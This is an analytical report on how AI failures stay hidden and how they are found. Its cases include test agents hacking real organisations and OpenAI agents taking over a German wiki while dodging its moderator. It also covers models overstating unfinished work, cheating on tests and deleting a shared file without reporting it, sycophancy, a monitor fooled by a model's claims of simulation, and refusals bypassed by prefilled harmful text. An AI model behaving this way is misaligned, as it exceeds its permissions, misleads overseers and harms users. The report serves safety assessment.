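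The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, which are the full records of what a model wrote and did. The agent overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked set contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in happened in January, so it went unnoticed for at least six months, despite a search for this kind of event.

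Anthropic then ran a much broader search, scanning about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed such signs, about 2 per cent of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This result supports the safety explanation, and it is far better evidence than a lack of scandal because somebody looked for incidents. If the scan catches only half of all such incidents, it would have had about a one in 1,000 chance of missing ten more, so a large number of hidden break-ins in those transcripts is very unlikely. It could still have missed one or two, since the chance of missing a single incident would be one in two.

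The scan's detection rate is uncertain. It found all four known incidents again, but a scan that catches half of incidents would do that about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic knew about all four before the scan began. A better check would be to plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds. The scan selected transcripts by signs of internet access, so it was a poor way to find other failures, such as an agent that lies about having tested its code. The total also leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

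A model that monitors another model can miss a failure because of the other model's written reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, built on a Claude model, on the PyPI incident, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic hid this reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. The wide scan did find this incident, but a buyer who hears that a developer monitors its agents should still ask whether anyone has tested the monitor on real failures.

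The rate also depends on the denominator. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Adding the run from January and dividing by 481 million gives about one in 69 million. The first denominator counts hacking exercises in which a model could have reached the internet, while the second consists mostly of transcripts with no sign of internet access. Neither rate is an estimate of how often a hospital's agent would do something similar.

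### How a second look changed the verdict

Even after people discover a failure, part of it can stay hidden if they misjudge its cause. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). By this account, the models broke into real systems because their testers had wrongly told them that nothing they could reach was real. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as a real company.

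By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they had written.

In one of the experiments that led to this change, Anthropic took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from computers during the incident and showed them, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real after only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but seldom did so during the task.

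Anthropic also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI attack, adding stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route in every replay only when a message stated outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated route.

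The example from July became less reassuring when Anthropic replayed the moment at which the newest model had stopped its attack. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck. The July account accurately described what the model did, but someone who knew only that account would have drawn the wrong lesson from it.

Some of the reassessment's findings were positive. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other agents or tried to conceal what they had done. The model in the January incident had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. Anthropic has also given METR access to investigate the incidents independently.

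Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to test whether newer models would behave the same way. In the simulation, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs involved a model taking at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into another organisation's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
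|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the program that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often customers' tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. The gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is more informative than the percentages themselves, although Anthropic warns against using the percentages to rank its models precisely.

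### The posts on a German wiki

In the early summer of 2026, AI agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had given the agents research tasks that involved searching the web, and they used the wiki to swap answers and ways around their restrictions.

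*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents whose posts were all public. They began posting links on DseWiki on 24 May, and on 2 June a moderator noticed the links and removed them as spam. Two weeks later, the agents started a burst of about 13,000 edits in a week. When they found that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last flurry at the start of July.

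The moderator had looked at the trace and acted on it, but had no particular reason to suspect a leading AI company's agents. People made that connection only in late August, when a small group of researchers went looking for stray AI agents after the Hugging Face breach. They asked an AI model which kinds of website an agent could write to even if its developer had tried to restrict it to reading, and the answers included old wikis.

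In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported evidence that the agents came from OpenAI. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

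Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Others said that people within the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The public learned of the wiki from outsiders, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared on 4 September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprinted a statement in which the company said that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and promised standards for sharing such incidents in future.

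Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more cases. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described about 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. One volunteer had an AI agent use the published data to search for odd names and phrases that the original agents reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. The recognition step is still incomplete for most of the sites, because agents probably wrote the posts but the volunteers could not link them to any company.

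### How long the failures stayed hidden

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Google confirmed its own case in September, which The Indian Express (2026) covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

| Failure | Began | Public learned of the developer's role | Who uncovered it |
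|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Claude's first three break-ins | April at the earliest | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | 24 May | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Claude's fourth break-in | January | September | Anthropic |

All of these failures had already happened by 20 July, but the public could not yet have held any of them against the company responsible. The delays range from ten days to more than seven months. These figures probably understate how long such failures stay hidden, because the table cannot include any that nobody has found yet. The failure discovered most quickly was the one whose victim was a large technology company. The dormant wiki and the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice, perhaps because they were less able to.

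The table covers tests and training runs, not released products, and the developers had left out many of the safeguards they put on released models. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such a test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. The summer's events show how long serious failures can go unseen, but they can't be used to estimate how often deployed models fail.

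Failures in deployment may be easier or harder to notice than failures in testing. Customers watch what their agents do and may complain, which nobody outside the company can do about a private test. But Anthropic had complete transcripts of its tests and could search them all within weeks. A developer may have much less access to what an agent does inside a customer's systems, and the customer may never look for failures.

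### Why incident databases have the same blind spots

The best-known databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports, so a failure generally has to make the news before it gets an entry. Consulting one is therefore unlikely to help a buyer avoid these problems.

The AI Incident Database is a searchable public catalogue. Its *Incident 1668* covers the German wiki and dates the incident to 24 May. The entry draws on a response from OpenAI and two press articles that appeared after the researchers went public. A buyer who checked the database in August would have found nothing about the wiki, although the posts had been online since May. The database accepts unreported cases only as "variants" of an incident it already lists, with the same causes, harms and AI system. A new kind of failure, which a buyer would most want to know about, must be reported elsewhere before the database will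 list it.

Press attention is also uneven. The same database has 25 reports on the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and one on OpenAI-linked agents that used Vanderbilt University's link-shortening service. A death understandably gets more coverage, but an incident with a single report would be missing from the database if one writer had covered something else.

Automated databases add errors of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The monitor listed the wiki incident three times in three days. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026)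 combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. A count of entries by year would include this one incident three times, twice in the wrong year.

Entries also depend on whether anyone looks for failures. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) exists because Anthropic searched its own files and published what it found. A developer that had the same failures but didn't search for them would have no entry. A sudden rise in entries may mean that models have got worse, or that more people have started looking, as they did after 21 July.

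Databases are still a good way to learn what kinds of failure are possible, and a buyer can use them to draw up questions for a developer. But to compare two developers by their number of entries, the buyer would also need to know how many transcripts each had searched, what it had looked for, and whether it would have published the results.

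## Looking for harms that users do not report

When a chatbot harms a user, that user is often the only witness. Newspapers, incident databases and complaint forms all depend on the user to report the harm, and many harmed users have no reason to.

Some users don't report a harmful answer because they like it. A person who suspects that their partner is manipulative may be pleased when a chatbot agrees, whether or not it is right. Others can't tell that an answer is wrong, since people tend to ask about subjects they don't know well, such as medicine or tax law. Some errors don't show in a single conversation. If a model advised women to ask for lower salaries than men, each user would see only one of the two answers. A bias like this can survive safety training. Harm can also build up slowly, so someone who comes to depend on a chatbot over a year may never have had a conversation worth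 complaining about.

When users do not report harms, almost none become visible, however often the model fails. To find them, a developer has to search conversations that nobody has complained about.

### Conversations that distort beliefs and choices

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. They use this term for cases where talking to an AI makes a person's beliefs less accurate, replaces the person's own value judgments, or leads the person to act against their own values.

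To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small Claude model first discarded conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. Anthropic reported the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study.

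| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the model's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

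The rates also varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all use, which pulled the average down. A counselling service that relied on the average would badly underestimate its own risk.

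In the severe cases involving beliefs, Claude often used words like "CONFIRMED" to agree with users who thought relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. The users usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it. In the cases involving actions, many users asked Claude to write messages to partners and relatives, and sent the messages as written.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. A developer looking for these conversations would therefore have found them less often among those rated thumbs down than among rated conversations as a whole.

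The pattern reversed, with approval well below average, when the text contained signs that users had made judgments or taken actions that weren't really their own. But this is partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs, and people who regret following advice naturally rate it badly. Users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still gave above-average approval, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

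### What "potential" establishes

A rating of severe potential means that a conversation had features that make harm more likely, not that harm followed. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's position. Doctors control patients' access to medicine and much of what patients know about their own illnesses, so every doctor has the potential to disempower patients, but whether a doctor does so depends on how they use that control.

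The researchers found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and their actions in about 1 in 5,600. They consider these figures a lower bound, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to the same conversation to say so. The signs are only indirect evidence, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people would have done better talking to a friend or to nobody.

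The classifier adds more uncertainty. Its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-step scale this counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreement. Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate could greatly inflate their number. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases involving beliefs. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the count. The rates are best read as orders of magnitude.

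Among the rated conversations, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not determine why. Anthropic says that its models have become less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Both could be true if people are bringing more personal problems to Claude. A model could then improve on every test that uses a fixed set of questions and still harm more people.

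### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings hide this kind of failure and can also contribute to it, because developers train models on them. OpenAI saw this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

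The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the company ran automated tests on the update, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly name sycophancy as a problem.

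None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company therefore had to weigh favourable results against a few experts' unease. It relied on the results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test could not have caught the problem by itself. If a model pleases people too much, making that fault somewhat worse can improve its score. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

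OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version.

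The public probably noticed because the change was sudden and crude. People could compare Saturday's ChatGPT with Wednesday's, and absurd praise is easy to share as a screenshot. ChatGPT also had so many users that the company could learn of the problem even if most of them didn't object. If OpenAI had made the model equally sycophantic in small steps over a year, users would have had a much harder time noticing the difference, and the ratings might have improved at every step.

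OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Developers can also replay past conversations with a new model before release, a test that does not depend on whether users like its answers.

Sharma and colleagues later tested whether training on preferences would correct the problem at Anthropic. They used a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and helps developers steer training. On 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering ones. This is less alarming than the GPT-4o episode, but it means developers can't count on ordinary preference training to remove disempowering answers.

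### Users in mental distress

OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users were in serious distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

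| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the estimates are rough. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

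These figures show how many people are in a position where a bad answer could do serious damage. For this kind of failure, they are a better guide to the number of relevant trials than ChatGPT's total use. They do not count failures by the model, since psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and people who have them use ChatGPT as other people do.

OpenAI estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had reduced unwanted answers in real conversations by 65 per cent for mental health and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. It did not give the rate before or after the update, so readers can't work out how many unwanted answers remain. A 65 per cent cut leaves 35 per cent of them, which could still be a large number with this many people at risk.

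OpenAI also ran the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The new version behaved as the company wanted in 92 per cent of them, and the previous version of GPT-5 in only 27 per cent. OpenAI chose these cases for their difficulty, so the percentages do not apply to distressed users in general. Still, the gap suggests that a model already in public use had considerable room for improvement.

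Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared answers and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If clinicians disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a user in crisis can hardly be expected to notice a bad one and report it.

Later evidence also supports the claim of improvement, although it again comes from the developer, OpenAI. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models compare how different versions of ChatGPT behaved in real conversations. The results were consistent with GPT-5 being better than GPT-4o at recognising distress and responding to it.

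### Following users' moods

Sheahan mainly wanted to find failures that nobody at OpenAI had thought to test for. The method assumes that people react when a model fails them, even if they don't realise that it has. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed this, and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. They then considered whether the model might have caused the change, and grouped the problems they found by theme.

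Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Some users described the problem outright, while others only changed their tone. Some violations appeared to be imperceptible to users.

One user asked for a small Excel program (a macro) to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but the model did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the code looked fine until the user ran it and lost the data. In another case, the model kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

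The method can also find harm to people outside the conversation. The judges flagged one user who seemed upset, and found that ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The recipient could not have known that ChatGPT had helped. Sheahan classes this as misuse by the user rather than misbehaviour by the model, and calls the catch fortunate because the judges were looking for signs of distress.

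If violations are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens, those conversations are a useful place to look for them. But most violations will still be in other conversations unless worsening moods are very common. For example, if the user's mood worsens in one conversation in ten, those conversations contain only about 18 per cent of all violations.

Users are especially unlikely to report flattery or confirmation of their delusions, because these tend to please them. A developer therefore also needs to check a random sample of conversations regardless of the user's mood, as Sharma and colleagues did. A user's distress isn't always a sign of harm either, since an honest answer about a bad diagnosis may upset someone.

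Sheahan found that newer models made better judges. GPT-5 was better than the older models o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity estimates were closer to those of human experts. Developers can therefore search old conversations again as their judges improve, and may find failures they missed before.

### Work that looks finished

People who use AI agents for work have a strong interest in getting correct results. They may still fail to report a problem, because an agent can leave a task unfinished and describe it as done. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes this in detail in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 up to April 2026.

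Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". The models often stopped early, skipped the difficult parts of a task and wrote reports that made the result sound complete. In one case Greenblatt asked a model to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

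In another case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, received error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure only when trying to use the computers. When asked directly, the models usually disclosed what they had left out, which suggests that they had the information but didn't report it until asked.

Having a second AI check the work helped, but the first AI's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer too. Anthropic's monitor was similarly susceptible to Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task.

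Greenblatt thinks the cause is probably training on tasks that are hard to grade, where a result that looks good can earn as much reward as one that is good. This would be a form of Goodhart's law, with the grader's impression as the target. Greenblatt does not think the models were secretly pursuing goals of their own.

Greenblatt's use was unusual because it involved very difficult tasks and agents that ran for a long time without supervision. Greenblatt expects the problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software. Greenblatt also gave about a 70 per cent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year for similar use, but thought it very likely to persist in work that even experts find hard to check. An AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*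 on the forum LessWrong, objecting to the essay's overall mood but not to its particular claims.

Larger experiments have since confirmed that apparent success can hide a lot of cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited 1,518 attempts individually. Under normal instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but they passed without cheating only 26.1 per cent of the time. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Earlier audits of such tests had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful attempts, so even people who looked for cheating had found little.

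Asking the model is not a reliable check either. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Greenblatt's experience was more encouraging, but Greenblatt often asked about a specific omission, and models may answer such questions more honestly than general ones about suspicious behaviour.

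### Whether reputation would have revealed the cheating

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

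The table shows six of the models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
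| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer who had ranked these models by their developers' public scandals would have been right to worry about Grok, which had praised Hitler the year before. But the buyer would probably also have ranked OpenAI near the bottom, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and taken over a German wiki that summer. OpenAI's model actually had the lowest rate. The scandals may even have contributed by giving OpenAI a strong reason to reduce cheating in its next models.

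Reputation would have been least useful for choosing between Google's models. The public mostly associates scandals with a company or a brand, and all three models are called Gemini. Yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Google's best-known embarrassment, over pictures of historical figures, would not have helped a buyer predict this difference.

Word of mouth among specialists may be more informative, because people who check an agent's work every day learn things that never become news. Greenblatt had heard from other users that OpenAI's coding agent was less prone to overselling its work than Anthropic's, which fits the order Gray Swan later found, although for older models. A hospital could ask a few such users, but they would have to be using the same version for similar tasks.

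Gray Swan's percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use, and a different test can rank the models differently. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results from hacking exercises, with 475 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, so Anthropic's model did slightly better in that test. AISI's test used earlier models than Gray Swan's and a different kind of task. A buyer can safely conclude from Gray Swan's results that 63 per cent is much worse than 1 per cent, but should give little weight to the difference between 1 and 4 per cent.

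An agent's surroundings can also change how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. A company that plans to run agents in teams therefore needs to test them in teams and to check the work itself as well as the agents' reports of it.

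## Finding out how deep refusal training goes

When a chatbot's harmful answer becomes public, the developer can respond with more refusal training, a new filter or both. This may stop that answer from appearing again, but an assessor also needs to know whether the model would still give the same help to someone who asked differently.

### The refusal training loop

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, writes or ranks responses to them, trains the model on the results and measures how often it refuses.

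The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, pairs each harmful request with a written refusal and makes the model more likely to produce it. Preference methods pair a good response with a bad one and train the model to favour the good one. Developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers, since a model trained only on refusals might learn to refuse everything. To report how well the training worked, researchers usually give the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer.

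Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ran this loop on several small open models. They used 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples chosen to discourage needless refusals. Before training, the model Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 36.7 per cent of direct requests from public test sets, and afterwards it gave none.

Suppose a user posts a chatbot's instructions for making a poison and the post goes viral. The developer can add that request and some variants to the training data, then repeat the rest of the training loop. It can also add a filter that blocks such requests or answers, which is quicker and leaves the model unchanged. If the developer adds the same wording to its tests, the measured refusal rate will rise even if the model still helps people who phrase the request differently.

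### Refusals in the first few words

The best-known evidence that refusals can be superficial comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), a study of models from 2023 and 2024. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the request and the answer so far. Qi and colleagues call safety training "shallow safety alignment" when it mainly changes these probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer.

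Researchers found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the original Llama model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests when it could start however it liked. When they made its answers start with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4 per cent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1 per cent. The model had learned from ordinary writing that a refusal usually follows an opening like these. Safety training could therefore make the model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase.

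To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained model with the original at each position in an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all possible next tokens of P·ln(P/Q), where P is the probability the safety-trained model gives a token and Q is the probability the original gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

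Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can only refuse or comply. At the first token, the safety-trained model gives refusing a probability of 99 per cent, and the original model gives it 30 per cent. The divergence is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.30) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.70), or about 1.14. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model gives refusing 5 per cent and the original gives it 3 per cent, so the divergence falls to about 0.006.

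The real models showed this pattern. When the researchers fed both versions the same harmful answers, the two diverged much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, both versions would continue it in much the same way.

A test with direct requests cannot show how deep refusal training goes. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first probability to zero, the product is zero, even if the second is still 1. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time, rising to 57.0 per cent with 40 tokens. In a similar test, the Mistral model that Xie and colleagues had trained to refuse every direct request continued harmfully 91.0 per cent of the time.

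Shallow refusals can also weaken without an attack. Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own data. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise harmless dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. The rate for Google's Gemma rose only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise its notes therefore shouldn't assume that the developer's refusal figures still apply.

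### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues proposed training the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They built 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins, then turns into a refusal. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued only 2.8 per cent of answers that began with five harmful tokens, and 4.5 per cent of those that began with 40. Its general abilities barely changed. It also resisted attacks that the examples did not imitate, though less well. On one test set, the success rate of an attack that adds computer-optimised text to the request fell from 65.6 per cent to 19.0 per cent.

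The recovery training also increased the KL divergence at later tokens. The divergence shows only that two models differ, so the attack tests were needed to show which one was safer.

The other remedy protects refusals during later fine-tuning by limiting how far the first five tokens' probabilities can move. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 3.2 per cent of the time with the limit and 23.4 per cent without it, and its summaries were almost as good with the limit. After deliberate training on harmful examples, the rates were 4.6 per cent with the limit and 88.9 per cent without it. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose the limit, but not on people who download the model and fine-tune it themselves.

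### Why training concentrates on the opening

Refusal training is shallow partly because ordinary training data seldom shows a model how to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals do not start them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never starts a harmful answer, so the training has nothing to penalise.

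*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why the opening of a refusal receives most of the training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the model's score for each token in the example by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.3, the increase is proportional to 0.7. If it gives a later word 0.99, because the rest of the refusal is predictable, the increase is proportional to only 0.01.

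The proof's assumption that later tokens are almost certain is too strong. In the two Llama models tested, the probability of the exact next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, since a refusal can continue in many ways. The model therefore still learns something from the later words, so the argument is better at explaining why training affects the opening most than why the effect should almost vanish afterwards.

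Lyu and colleagues also showed that extending refusal training deeper into an answer from its start is not enough. They let a refusal begin normally, inserted a short harmful passage partway through and had the model continue. The table gives the share of harmful continuations for versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat when the passage was 25 tokens long.

| Extra training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage within a refusal |
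|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5% | 2.7% |

Each kind of recovery training worked best against the failure it imitated. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the 2025 paper, similarly said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

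Newer training methods reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard preference method did. An assessor therefore can't assume that a current model's refusal training is as shallow as Llama-2's was.

### Where refusal sits inside a model

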